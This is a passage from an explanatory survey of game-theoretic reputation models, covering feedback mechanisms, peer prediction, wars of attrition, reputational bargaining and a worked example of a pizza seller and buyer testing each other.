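Jurca and Faltings take the size of the penalty as given and leave the operator to produce it. Dellarocas's *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (2003) analyses a system that produces the penalty through prices. A seller auctions one item per round to buyers who each appear only once. The winner rates the result as good or bad, and the site shows later buyers only how many of roughly the last N ratings were bad.

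In the best equilibrium for the seller, he always makes an effort while he has no bad ratings. Each bad rating lowers the probability of effort by a fixed amount. Buyers then expect worse service and bid less, which punishes the seller. Dellarocas gives an example in which N is 30, effort succeeds 90% of the time, a seller who makes no effort always fails, and a good item sells for 1.5 times the cost of effort. One bad rating then lowers the probability of effort from 1 to about 0.97, and thirty lower it to about 0.15.

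A new seller with a clean record earns the same whatever N is, provided buyers value good service enough relative to the cost of effort. With the example's other figures unchanged, a site that showed only the latest rating would do just as well. A single bad rating would then lower the probability of effort to about 0.18, but one good rating would restore it. Dellarocas proves that even publishing the complete history of ratings could not raise the seller's best payoff.

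Some of the punishment falls on sellers who were merely unlucky, because buyers can't tell them from lazy ones and have to bid less after any bad rating. In the example, this costs the seller about a third of the profit he would make if he could commit to making an effort. Jurca and Faltings avoid the loss by letting him refund failures before anyone rates him, but this works only where he knows the service has failed. A courier knows when a pizza is late, but someone who posts a parcel may never hear that it got lost.

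The two schemes are also harder to combine than they seem. Jurca and Faltings write that an operator can use any feedback system that meets their constraints. In Dellarocas's equilibrium, a bad rating costs the seller exactly enough to make effort worthwhile. This loss equals the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of success, which with the pizza figures is 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81. The loss is less than the price of 1, so a seller with a late pizza would rather keep the money and take the bad rating, even if he were sure the buyer would complain.

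The penalty of 2.5 in the pizza example is about three times as large, so it requires a harsher punishment. An operator could ban sellers at random after a complaint, but this deters only sellers who expect good profits from staying. Jurca and Faltings also suggest selling each seller a licence and cancelling part of it after every complaint. The operator can then set the penalty as high as it likes, whatever the profit on a pizza.

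Dellarocas assumes that buyers rate honestly. A buyer who will never meet the seller again gains nothing from leaving a rating, whether honest or not, and about half of eBay's sales at the time received none. Dellarocas shows that a site does best to count a missing rating as a good one. Occasional mistaken ratings do more harm, because they lower the seller's best payoff. The system then works only if buyers value good service even more relative to the cost of effort.

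### Paying one-time buyers for the truth

Other researchers have tried to reward honest ratings without relying on repeat business. In the peer-prediction method (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), a site pays each reviewer an amount that depends on how her report compares with someone else's. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes related methods in which the payment can depend on all the other reports in a batch.

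Such payments suit products like cameras, where every buyer gets the same model. A buyer whose camera takes blurred pictures has reason to think that other buyers' cameras do too, so her own experience helps her predict their reports. The site can then set the payments so that she expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. A pizza seller, however, decides separately for each customer whether to hurry. If buyers already know how often he hurries, a buyer who gets a cold pizza learns nothing about the next customer's, and the site has nothing to base the payments on.

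Witkowski (2012), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, proves that the method fails for this reason when buyers are sure of the seller's type. It works if they think he may be a committed type, who always makes his best effort, but are not certain. Suppose buyers initially think there is a 20% chance that the seller is committed, and that customers have a good experience 90% of the time with a committed seller and 60% with an ordinary one. After a good experience, a buyer thinks the seller is slightly more likely to be committed and gives the next buyer a 68% chance of a good experience. After a bad one, she puts that chance at 62%.

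The site can use this gap of about six percentage points to reward honest reports. It could pay 0.35 more for a good report than for a bad one if the next buyer also reports a good experience, and 0.65 less if the next buyer reports a bad one. A buyer who had a good experience then gains about 0.03 on average by saying so, and one who had a bad experience loses about 0.03 on average by claiming it was good. These margins are small, but the site can scale up all the payments until they outweigh the trouble of writing a review or a bribe from a rival.

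Witkowski knew of only one earlier scheme, by Jurca and Faltings, that gave buyers a reason to report honestly on a seller who chooses his effort. It needs the seller to be unsure of the buyer's type, and it doesn't suit auction sites because it also needs buyers who come back. Witkowski's scheme works without returning buyers, but it needs buyers to be unsure of the seller's type.

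## When both sides have a reputation to protect

In Jurca and Faltings's model, the seller wonders whether the buyer will always complain, but the buyer has no doubts about the seller. Suppose instead that she thinks he may be a greedy seller who will never improve. After twenty complaints in a row, he will be fairly sure that she will complain again. But she will also be fairly sure that he won't improve, because he has delivered twenty cold pizzas.

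Kreps and Wilson solved a contest of this kind in the second half of their 1982 paper. Which side gives in first depends on each side's prior about the other's type, what each loses by holding out, and what each stands to win.

### Two firms that may both be strong

The monopolist now faces a single rival that has many chances to enter and may also be strong. If the monopolist fights entry with a price war, the entrant earns b − 1. A weak entrant has b between 0 and 1, so it loses money in a price war. A strong entrant has b above 1, so it profits from entering whatever the monopolist does. Let p be the monopolist's reputation for being strong and q the entrant's.

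A strong entrant always enters and a strong monopolist always fights, so the first firm to do anything else reveals that it is weak. If the entrant stays out, the game becomes the one-sided game, in which the monopolist's reputation deters the entrant. If the monopolist acquiesces, the entrant enters every time from then on. Until one of these happens, two weak firms both lose money, each hoping the other will give in first.

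Kreps and Wilson call the full round-by-round solution "extraordinarily tedious", so they make the rounds very short and the stakes of each round correspondingly small. In the limit, time runs continuously from T down to 0. The payoffs of weak firms with time t left are as follows.

| What happens | Weak monopolist | Weak entrant |
|---|---|---|
| The fight goes on | −1 per unit of time | −(1 − b) per unit of time |
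| The entrant gives in | at from then on | 0 |
| The monopolist gives in | 0 | bt from then on |

### How fast each side gives in

In equilibrium, weak firms randomise over when to give in, so each must be indifferent between giving in now and holding out a little longer. Holding out for a short time h costs a weak monopolist h. If the entrant gives in at a rate x, the chance that it does so in this time is xh, and the monopolist then gains at. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

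x = 1/(at).

A weak entrant loses (1 − b)h by holding out and gains bt if the monopolist gives in, so the monopolist must give in at the rate (1 − b)/(bt) to keep the entrant indifferent.

These are the rates the opponent expects, averaged over both types. Strong firms never give in, so weak ones must give in faster, at 1/(at(1 − q)) for the weak entrant and (1 − b)/(bt(1 − p)) for the weak monopolist.

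The rate at which each firm gives in depends on the other firm's payoffs. A monopolist with a lot to win will keep fighting for even a small chance that its rival gives in, so the rival gives in slowly. Both rates rise as time runs out, because the prize shrinks while the daily cost of fighting stays the same.

By Bayes' rule, a firm that holds out gains reputation at the same rate at which its opponent expected it to give in. So q grows at the proportional rate 1/(at) and p at the rate (1 − b)/(bt). Dividing one by the other, each 1% rise in p comes with a rise of c% in q, where

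c = b / ((1 − b)a).

It follows that q = kpᶜ for some constant k. To find k, note that both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, explain why in a closely related contest. If the monopolist's reputation reached 1 first, a weak entrant would have no hope left and would give in immediately. A weak monopolist would see this coming and would refuse to give in during the last moments before it. But then the entrant would have had no reason to keep fighting during those moments. So the path passes through the point where p and q are both 1, which makes k equal to 1, and the curve is

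q = pᶜ.

The exponent c is the entrant's ratio of prize to fighting cost, b/(1 − b), divided by the monopolist's ratio, a.

### Who gives in at the start

The two priors will rarely lie exactly on this curve. If q is below pᶜ, a weak entrant gives in at once with a probability just high enough that, if the entrant does come in, its reputation jumps up to the curve. If q is above pᶜ, the monopolist may give in at once, and its reputation jumps if it fights.

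If a = 2 and b = 1/2, then c = 1/2 and the curve is q = √p. If the monopolist's reputation is p = 0.1, the entrant's dividing point is q = √0.1 ≈ 0.316.

If q is 0.1, the entrant is in the weaker position. It gives in at once with probability 1 − 0.1/0.316, or 0.68. This is an average over both types. A strong entrant never gives in, so a weak one gives in at once with probability 0.76. If q is 0.4, the monopolist is in the weaker position. Its reputation would have to be 0.4², or 0.16, to match the entrant's, so it gives in at once with probability 1 − 0.1/0.16, or 0.375. For a weak monopolist, the probability is 0.42.

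The side in the weaker position expects a payoff of zero if it is weak, because it is indifferent between fighting and giving in at once. The other side gains only from the chance that its opponent gives in at once. At q = 0.1, a weak monopolist expects 0.68 × 2T, or about 1.37T, compared with 2T if the entrant were known to be weak. Once the entrant's reputation is above 0.316, the monopolist's reputation of 0.1 adds nothing to its expected payoff.

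The table shows the case where both start at 0.1 and the contest can last 20 months. The rates are monthly, and the first row describes the situation just after the entrant comes in.

| Months left | Monopolist's reputation | Entrant's reputation | Rate at which the monopolist gives in | Rate at which the entrant gives in | Chance that the fight lasts this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 5% | 2.5% | 32% |
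| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1% |

With two months left, any weak firm has given in. There is a 1% chance that both firms are strong, in which case they fight until the end.

Once the fight has started, the monopolist gives in twice as fast as the entrant, although it started in the better position. Its advantage came entirely from the 68% chance that the entrant never starts a fight. An entrant that comes in shows that it is more likely to be strong, and from then on neither firm, if weak, expects to gain from the fight.

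The length of the contest doesn't change these odds, since halving T only makes everything happen twice as fast. Small doubts still have a large effect, but the effect now depends on how the two doubts compare. If both reputations start at one in a thousand, the entrant gives in at once with probability 0.97. When the two doubts are equal and very small, the firm with the higher ratio of prize to cost nearly always wins without a fight. If b were 3/4, the entrant's ratio would be 3 and the monopolist's 2, so the monopolist would give in instead.

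Kreps and Wilson acknowledge gaps in their argument. They look only for equilibria in which strong firms always fight or enter, and they are "quite sure", without having checked every detail, that their continuous-time solution is the limit of the version with separate rounds. The check matters because a continuous-time game can have equilibria that are impossible in a finite number of rounds, such as one in which a monopolist deters entry even though everyone knows it is weak.

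### Why both need a lasting stake

Kreps and Wilson describe a very different contest, in which the monopolist meets a series of entrants who each play once. The entrants are either all strong or all weak, and the monopolist doesn't know which. A weak first entrant would bear the whole loss from pretending to be strong, while later entrants would get the benefit. So it nearly always stays out, which reveals that it is weak. The monopolist still has a reputation to protect, so if it is weak, it will often fight the first few entries to deter weak entrants.

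A tourist who buys one pizza is like the first entrant. She may dislike being cheated, but she has no reason to make a sacrifice for a reputation that will benefit only other tourists. A regular customer would benefit from it herself, and the seller could lose or exploit her future orders. Both sides can have a reason to keep up a pretence that hurts them in the short run only if the buyer may return.

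### Haggling with a stubborn opponent

In Abreu and Gul's model, holding out hurts both sides by delaying the deal. Suppose a seller and a buyer are haggling over a house, and a sale would create a gain of 1 for them to divide. The seller demands a share α_S and the buyer demands α_B, which add up to more than 1. Each may be a stubborn type who will never take less, the seller with probability z_S and the buyer with probability z_B. The seller gets 1 − α_B if he gives in and α_S if the buyer does. Their discount rates are r_S and r_B.

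A buyer who waits a day loses the interest on the 1 − α_S that she could have had by giving in. If he gives in, she gains α_B − (1 − α_S), which is the amount by which the two demands overlap. She is indifferent if the seller gives in at the rate

λ_S = r_B(1 − α_S) / (α_S + α_B − 1).

The buyer's rate, λ_B, has the same form with the letters exchanged. As long as neither gives in, the seller's reputation grows exponentially at the rate λ_S, and if he doesn't give in at the start it reaches 1 after a time

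T_S = ln(1/z_S) / λ_S.

The two reputations must again reach 1 at the same time, so the side whose reputation would take longer must give in at the start with positive probability. If that side is the seller, he gives in with probability 1 − z_S e^(λ_S T_B), averaged over his two types.

A trader who makes a greedier demand builds his reputation more slowly, because his opponent has less to lose by waiting and more to gain if he gives in. A small chance that he will give in is then enough to keep her waiting, and since she hardly expects him to, she learns little when he doesn't.

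In the table, the buyer always demands 0.6. Each side has a discount rate of 1% a day and is stubborn with probability 1%.

| Seller's demand | Days the seller needs | Days the buyer needs | Who may give in at once | Normal seller's payoff | Normal buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 | 115 | Buyer, with probability 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 230 | 230 | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
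| 0.8 | 921 | 461 | Seller, with probability 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A seller who demands 0.8 gets no more than the 0.4 he could have had by accepting the buyer's terms on the first day. If he demands 0.5, he expects 0.46. In the middle row, neither side has an advantage, and delay destroys a fifth of the gain. The two still agree eventually unless both are stubborn, which has a probability of one in 10,000.

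A demand for nearly everything would take almost forever to become credible. The greedy pizza seller comes close to demanding that much, since he leaves the buyer barely better off than if she went elsewhere. However, a buyer who tests him also has to pay for cold pizzas, and this model leaves out that expense.

Patience also helps the seller. The more impatient the buyer, the faster he has to give in to keep her waiting, and the faster his reputation grows. If he is far more patient than she is, he can get from a normal buyer nearly the largest share that any of his stubborn types demands. This resembles Schmidt's theorem for repeated games.

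### Why haggling becomes a waiting game

Abreu and Gul start from bargaining in which both sides can keep making new offers, and show that when offers are frequent, each side's choice reduces to holding out or giving in completely. Suppose the seller makes a compromise offer. The buyer now knows that he is normal, but he still doesn't know whether she is stubborn. Roger Myerson had shown that, in this position, the side known to be normal accepts the other's demand almost immediately. A compromise offer therefore leads to nearly the same result as giving in. Revealing that one is rational "basically means admitting defeat", as Levin (2006) writes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model.

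In Abreu and Gul's model, the order of offers also doesn't matter once both sides have stated their demands. Any timetable that lets both sides make offers often enough leads to the same outcome. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 bargaining model, which has no stubborn types, the split depends on how long each side has to wait to make a counter-offer, even if both waits last only seconds.

A normal bargainer may have several stubborn types to imitate. A demand that many normal people make is weak evidence of stubbornness, so it puts less pressure on the other side to concede. In equilibrium, normal bargainers spread themselves across demands so that all the demands they use give the same expected payoff. The equilibrium outcome is still unique.

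As stubborn types become very rare on both sides, small differences in how fast each side builds its reputation become decisive. With demands of 0.5 and 0.6, reducing the probability of a stubborn type from 1% to one in a million raises the probability that the buyer gives in at once from 0.60 to 0.94. If the possible demands are varied enough, the seller can secure a share of nearly r_B/(r_S + r_B) and the buyer nearly all the rest. Two equally patient people would split the gain in half, and a buyer twice as impatient as the seller would get a third. Normal bargainers choose demands that are almost compatible, so there is hardly any delay.

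Real haggling differs from this limit. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) cite data from eBay's Best Offer system, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement and many fail altogether. They take this as a reason to study stubborn types that are not vanishingly rare.

### Winning a repeated game

A bargaining contest ends when one side gives in and signs a deal. In a repeated game, the buyer and seller have to keep dealing with each other after one gives in. If the folk theorem applied to the rest of the game, giving in could lead to almost any outcome, and nobody could say how hard either side should fight to avoid it.

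Atakan and Ekmekci avoid this problem by using their one-sided result for equally patient players who move in turn. Once one player has given in, only the other still has a reputation, so the one-sided result applies to the rest of the game, and the player who held out gets nearly the best possible payoff.

Their two-sided theorem says that, as the players meet more and more often, all equilibrium payoffs approach those of a single war of attrition. The theorem assumes that each player is either normal or committed to one particular strategy. The seller gives in at the rate rl_B/g, where l_B is the buyer's loss per unit of time while both hold out and g is the extra payoff from winning, both measured from the payoff of the side that gives in. As in bargaining, the side whose reputation would take longer to reach 1 gives in at the start with positive probability.

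Their example is a couple who each get 2 from an evening at their own favourite place, 1 at the other's favourite and 0 if they go separately. While both insist, each loses 1 compared with giving in, and the winner gains 1, so each gives in at the rate r. Suppose she is stubborn with probability 10% and he with probability 1%. His reputation would take twice as long as hers to build, so he gives in on the first evening with probability 0.9. A normal woman then averages 1.9 and a normal man averages 1. She would do even better if evenings apart hurt him more, because she would have to give in faster to keep him holding out, and her reputation would therefore grow faster.

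The published version, *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2013), separately treats games in which both players want the same outcome. These games have no war of attrition, and both players get their highest payoffs. The theorem also extends to the games of strictly conflicting interests for which Cripps and colleagues had a one-sided result.

The pizza trade fits neither version, because the buyer can't see the seller's effort and the seller does best by cheating her now and then. So no theorem here proves that a war of attrition occurs when an honest-looking buyer meets a greedy-looking seller, though it is plausible.

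### Contracts and soft types

The end of the contest also becomes predictable if the players can sign a binding agreement about the rest of the game. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies players who act in every round while they negotiate, as a firm and a union do during a dispute. If both players are known to be normal, a folk theorem applies even with contracts. If each may be one of many stubborn types, the payoffs approach a single point as the probability of those types goes to zero.

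That point is a solution that John Nash proposed in 1953. Each side first chooses a threat, meaning how it will act as long as there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂. The sides then agree on the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Suppose two sides are dividing a total of 1, and their threats would leave one with 0.2 and the other with nothing if they failed to agree. An agreement adds 0.8, which they share equally, so they end up with 0.6 and 0.4. A threat is useful to a side if it raises what that side would get without an agreement or lowers what its opponent would get.

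In Abreu and Pearce's model, a player can secure nearly this payoff by always asking for it, accepting nothing less and carrying out the threat in the meantime. The result is the same even if the stubborn types follow much more complicated plans, such as raising their demands over time or punishing concessions. The contract matters because the opponent knows exactly what she will get by signing it. Without one, she might hesitate to give in for fear of how the other side would treat her afterwards.

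Abreu and Pearce also assume that stubborn types announce their plans truthfully at the start. A normal player can make a false announcement, but a stubborn type can't pretend to be another stubborn type. Wolitzky (2011) shows in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* that the prediction fails without this assumption.

In Wolitzky's example, a prisoners' dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A tough type always defects, demands 1 and never accepts less. If this is the only stubborn type, every normal player gets exactly 1, however rare the tough types are.

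Now suppose that only one stubborn player in K is tough and the rest are soft. A soft type defects and demands 1 too, but may give in at any moment. Wolitzky sets the chance of this so that stubborn players as a group initially give in at the discount rate r. An opponent who accepts the demand gets 1 immediately. One who holds out for 2 gets it at the rate r, and its discounted value is

∫₀^∞ e^(−2rt) × 2r dt = 1.

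The opponent therefore loses nothing by waiting until all the soft types have given in, which takes ln K / r. With K = 10 and a discount rate r of 1% a day, that is 230 days. After that, waiting no longer makes sense.

A normal player who imitates the tough type would have to wait just as long before a normal opponent accepted the demand of 1, so imitating is worth at most 1/K. Normal players prefer to reveal at the start that they are normal, which the model allows, and accept the equilibrium split. Any efficient split that gives each of them more than 1/K is possible. With K = 10, that includes every share between 0.1 and 1.9.

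Wolitzky proves a general version. For any set of stubborn types, shifting most of their probability to soft types, without changing their total probability, can produce nearly any efficient split that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. Each original type can keep at least 1/K of its probability, where K doesn't depend on the original set of types. Greater patience doesn't restore the prediction, because the soft types then take longer to give in and the delay reduces payoffs as much as before. Fudenberg and Levine's result avoids this problem because only one player is patient.

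The two results are compatible. Abreu and Pearce's prediction holds if a player can tell at the start which stubborn type the opponent is or claims to be. Wolitzky's objection requires soft types to be common compared with tough ones, though both can be rare compared with normal players. Abreu and Pearce (2015) later supported the same solution in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* by developing a suggestion that Nash had made but not pursued.

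Wolitzky's assumption is more natural for ordinary trade. A buyer who complains about a cold pizza doesn't tell the seller whether she will still be complaining in a year, and he couldn't rely on her word if she did. People who complain for a few months and then give up are probably much more common than people who never stop. A seller who believes this has good reason to keep testing a buyer who has complained every time so far.

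### One reputation in two disputes

All these contests are between two parties who deal only with each other. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player, such as a government in debt, that negotiates with two creditors at the same time. The central player is either stubborn towards both or normal towards both, and everyone sees any concession. Conceding to one creditor would show the other that the central player is normal, so in equilibrium it concedes to both at once.

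The model has a unique equilibrium. If the government's reputation is at least as high as each creditor's, the outcome is the same as in two separate negotiations. If one creditor has the highest reputation of the three, having a single reputation never helps the government and may hurt it.

Suppose each dispute is worth 1, and the side that gives in gets 0.4 while the other gets 0.6. The figures below are normal players' equilibrium payoffs for one set of reputations.

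| | Initial reputation | Payoff from separate negotiations | Payoff with one shared reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong creditor | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Government | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weak creditor | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

At first the strong creditor waits, so only the weak one might give in to the government. But each day of delay postpones the government's gains from settling both disputes. To keep the government fighting, the weak creditor has to give in twice as fast as he would in a separate negotiation, so his reputation grows faster. In separate negotiations, the weak creditor would have given in on the first day with probability 0.25, but now the government gives in to both creditors on the first day with probability 0.18.

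The weak creditor gains more if the government has more at stake in its other dispute. His payoff would rise to 0.46 if the strong creditor's dispute were worth 2. When the government's reputation is the lowest of the three, sharing it between the disputes doesn't change the government's total payoff, but it still moves money from the strong creditor to the weak one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also prove that the government's loss can persist even as stubborn types become very rare. Their simulations suggest that the pattern continues with three creditors.

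The same problem arises if the creditors see only that the government has reached an agreement, without learning who gave in. The agreement alone makes it more likely that the government is normal, which can force it to give in to the other creditor immediately.

Jurca and Faltings treat each customer separately, which is reasonable if a pizza seller's customers never hear about one another's refunds. If the refunds were public, a seller who gave in to one persistent buyer would reveal to all the others that he isn't greedy by nature, and he would have to weigh that against the price of a single pizza.

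## Greedy sellers and how long a buyer will test them

Jurca and Faltings introduced the greedy seller briefly near the end of their paper, among their ideas for future research. They suggest studying cases where the buyer is also unsure of the seller's type, and they single out a seller who always likes to hold the buyer to "a continuation payoff arbitrarily close to the minimal one". A continuation payoff is the average payoff a player can expect from the present round onwards. For the pizza buyer, the minimum is 0.8.

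They expected to find a limit, k_C, on how many rounds a normal buyer would be willing to test such a seller, just as k_P is the most times a seller will deliver a cold pizza to a buyer who reports every one. If k_P is smaller than k_C, they write, reputation will work in the buyer's favour. The seller "will give up first" in what they call a psychological war and go back to serving her well.

The passage contains no formula for k_C and no argument that the side with the lower limit gives in first, so it is a conjecture, and nobody seems to have proved it since. The nearest result is Atakan and Ekmekci's two-sided theorem. In an early version, they credit Cripps and colleagues with conjecturing that two equally patient players, each of whom might be committed, would end up in something like a war of attrition. Atakan and Ekmekci proved this for a wide set of games, but the pizza trade isn't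 one of them. Their committed types also follow a fixed strategy, and the greedy seller doesn't have one yet.

### An aim without a plan

A greedy seller wants to hold the buyer to her minimum, and he can do this in several ways. He can skip the effort at random on one order in eleven and never refund a late pizza, which earns him about 0.27 a round. He can refund late pizzas and skip the effort slightly more often. He can also deliver every pizza cold, but then the buyer leaves for the restaurant, where she gets 0.8, and he earns nothing once she has gone.

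The buyer can't learn about a type defined only by its aim, because to apply Bayes' rule she needs to know how likely a greedy seller is to deliver the next pizza cold, whatever has happened so far. Her continuation payoff also depends on her own future choices, so the seller must predict those choices before his aim determines his next move.

The strong monopolist in the chain-store game is simpler than the greedy seller. It fights every entry, everyone can see this, and it does best when the rival stays away. A greedy seller needs the buyer he cheats to keep coming back, so he has to know what her alternative is worth. If the restaurant cut its prices, that alternative would improve and he would have to cheat her less.

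The stubborn bargainer asks for a fixed share of the gain and doesn't need to know anything about the other side. The contest ends once somebody accepts. A greedy seller's contest with the buyer doesn't end with one acceptance, because the buyer decides again with every order whether to tolerate him.

A seller can also look stubborn when he is only protecting himself from a loss. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022), a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and only the seller knows his production cost. A rational seller whose cost is above a certain level never accepts the buyer's offer. When truly obstinate types are very rare, which side may give in at the start depends on how fast the buyer concedes compared with a seller who has one particular cost, as long as the buyer thinks that cost is possible.

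### Sellers who find effort expensive

The same confusion can arise over quality. A normal seller may cheat often because effort costs him a lot, not because he wants to hold the buyer to her minimum. Harry Pei studies such sellers in *Trust and Betrayals*, where no type is committed to a particular strategy.

A patient seller meets a series of buyers who each play once and see everything that happened before. If a buyer doesn't trust him, both get 0. If she trusts him and he puts in low effort, he gets 1 and she loses c. If he puts in high effort, he gets 1 − θ and she gains b. Only he knows θ, his cost of high effort, which is either θ₁ or the larger θ₂. Both types are tempted to cheat, but the θ₂ type is tempted more. A buyer is willing to trust him if she thinks the probability of high effort is at least γ\* = c/(b + c).

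If the seller could commit publicly, he would make a high effort with probability exactly γ\* and get 1 − γ\*θ. Pei proves that the most a very patient seller of type j can get in equilibrium is, in the limit,

v\*ⱼ = (1 − γ\*θⱼ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γ\*θ₁).

The second factor is below 1 and can be read as the share of rounds in which buyers trust the seller. It depends only on the lowest cost that buyers think possible.

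The formula comes from a limit on the low-cost seller's payoff. He has no better type to imitate, so he can't earn more from his reputation than he would if buyers knew his cost. They trust him only if he sometimes makes a high effort, and he must then be willing to make one every time, which would earn him at most 1 − θ₁. Suppose buyers trust with probability x and he makes a high effort with probability γ. His payoff, x(1 − γθ₁), can't exceed 1 − θ₁, so x is at most (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁). A high-cost seller who copies him gets x(1 − γθ₂), which is largest when γ is as low as buyers will accept.

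Take b = c = 1, so that buyers need an even chance of high effort, and costs of 0.2 and 0.6.

| Seller's cost of effort | Most he can get if buyers know it | Most he can get if they don't | Payoff from public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Only the high-cost seller gains from the doubt. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, buyers raise the probability they assign to his cost being low after high effort and lower it after low effort, so he can run his reputation down and build it up again. Buyers stop learning when that probability reaches 1 or when he has cheated too often. From then on, he exerts high effort whenever a buyer trusts him.

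A seller with ordinary motives can leave buyers with as little as a greedy one would. The working-paper version of *Trust and Betrayals* allows any number of cost types. In its equilibria that are best for the seller, a type with neither the lowest nor the highest cost makes a high effort in a share γ\* of the rounds in which buyers trust him. With b = c = 1, γ\* is one half, so buyers gain 1 in half of those rounds and lose 1 in the other half, and would have done just as well by staying away.

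In every equilibrium that gives the seller nearly his highest payoff, every type of seller varies his action across the rounds in which buyers trust him. A high-cost seller who always made a low effort would end up with almost nothing, because buyers would recognise the pattern after a limited number of rounds and stop trusting him.

These results are mainly about buyers who play once. Pei's equilibrium also works with a single regular buyer, however patient she is, because she can't gain by departing from it. But the proof that the seller can't do better applies only if the buyer cares very little about the future.

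High costs and greed call for different responses from a regular customer. Suppose a prompt courier costs the pizza seller 0.95 instead of 0.8. Good service still earns him 0.04 an order, but the threat of losing her keeps him honest only if δ is above about 0.96, up from 0.84. With the daily discount factor of 0.996 from Jurca and Faltings's example, she could keep him honest by ordering every nine days, but not every thirteen. A greedy seller would cheat her at either frequency. She can't tell from a few cold pizzas whether the seller is greedy or has high costs.

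### A limit for the buyer

Calculating k_C requires a fixed strategy for the greedy seller. The simplest is to always deliver a cold pizza and keep the money. The calculation below applies Jurca and Faltings's last-test method to the buyer. It is only an illustration and isn't in their paper.

The buyer tests the seller by ordering again and reporting the pizza if it is cold. Consider the last time she is willing to do this, and let π be the probability she gives to his staying greedy. If he does, she pays for a useless pizza and a fine of 0.01, so she gets −1.01 in this round and goes to the restaurant from then on. If he gives in, she gets at most 0.99 in this round and every later one. Ordering is therefore worth at most

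(1 − π) × 0.99 + π[(1 − δ)(−1.01) + δ × 0.8].

She can have 0.8 by leaving at once. Let G be what she gains per round if he gives in, 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19, and let L be what she loses in the round of a failed test, 0.8 + 1.01 = 1.81. She orders only if

π ≤ G / [G + (1 − δ)L].

With δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.19/0.2805, or about 0.68. The buyer is willing to order even when she thinks the seller will probably cheat her again, because a success would benefit her for a long time.

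By the counting lemma, her limit against a seller who delivers every pizza cold is

k_C = ln μ_S / ln 0.68, rounded down.

This is 4 if her prior that he is greedy is 0.2, and 2 if it is 0.4. As with k_P, working backwards from the last test gives the same limit for the whole series.

In one respect, this limit is more reliable than k_P. A buyer who gives up is sure of 0.8 because the seller has no influence over the restaurant, whereas a seller who gives up is sure of 0.19 only if the buyer keeps ordering after a refund.

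The answer changes completely if the buyer can only complain or stay silent. The greedy seller must then be the one who cheats on one order in eleven, because a buyer who silently accepted a cold pizza every time would get −1 a round. With this seller, silence is worth about 0.8 a round.

A complaint now costs her only the fine, which is 0.0005 after weighting by 1 − δ. If the complaint makes him give in, she gains 0.19 in every later round, which is worth 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.1805. She therefore keeps complaining as long as she thinks the next complaint has at least a 0.28% chance of working. The threshold for π rises from 0.68 to 0.997, and with a prior of 0.2 the limit is about 580 complaints. If one pizza in ten is cold and she orders every thirteen days, she would need more than two hundred years to reach that limit.

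The table shows these limits beside k_P for the same seller's penalty of 2.5. The first column gives μ_B for the seller's limit and μ_S for the buyer's.

| Prior | Seller's limit k_P | Buyer's limit k_C if she can leave | Buyer's limit k_C if she can only keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | about 330 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | about 430 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | about 580 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | about 830 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 11 | about 1,660 |

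### What moves the two limits

Suppose μ_B is 0.2, so that the seller will test the buyer at most three times, and suppose the buyer can leave. If her prior that he is greedy is also 0.2, she will test him at most four times, and Jurca and Faltings's condition favours her. If her prior is 0.4, her limit is two and the condition favours him. The condition switches to favouring him when her prior rises above about 0.21, because her limit then drops to three and no longer exceeds his.

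Each side's limit generally falls as it becomes more suspicious of the other. A buyer does better if the seller has met many honest customers and if she herself has heard little about greedy sellers. When a prior falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit only about doubles.

A heavier penalty for the seller lowers k_P but doesn't change k_C. The buyer's fine doesn't change k_P. If she can leave, it hardly changes k_C either, because most of what she loses in a failed test is the price of the pizza and the dinner she could have had elsewhere. Raising the fine from 0.01 to 0.5 then lowers k_C only from four to three. If she can only keep quiet, the fine is all she loses, and the same increase lowers k_C from 580 to 10.

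Greater patience raises both limits, but hers rises faster when she can leave. With both priors at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, each side will test the other at most twice. When δ is 0.95, the limits are three tests for him and four for her, and when it is 0.99, they are ten and seventeen. She gains 0.19 a round from winning and he gains about 0.08, so a longer future matters more to her.

The condition can also fail because the buyer has less to gain. Suppose even a prompt courier is late one time in twenty instead of one in a hundred. Good service is then worth 0.95 to the buyer, so she can gain only 0.15 a round, and her limit drops to three. The seller's limit is still three, so the condition fails even though neither side's prior or penalty has changed.

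### Why the lower limit doesn't decide the contest

The comparison of three with four, or with two, is flawed because the two limits make different assumptions about what the buyer does when she gives in. The seller's limit assumes that she keeps ordering and doesn't complain, which earns him 0.27 a round, while the buyer's limit assumes that she leaves, which earns him nothing. A normal seller would rather serve her well for 0.19 than lose her, so he doesn't want to convince her that all his pizzas will be cold.

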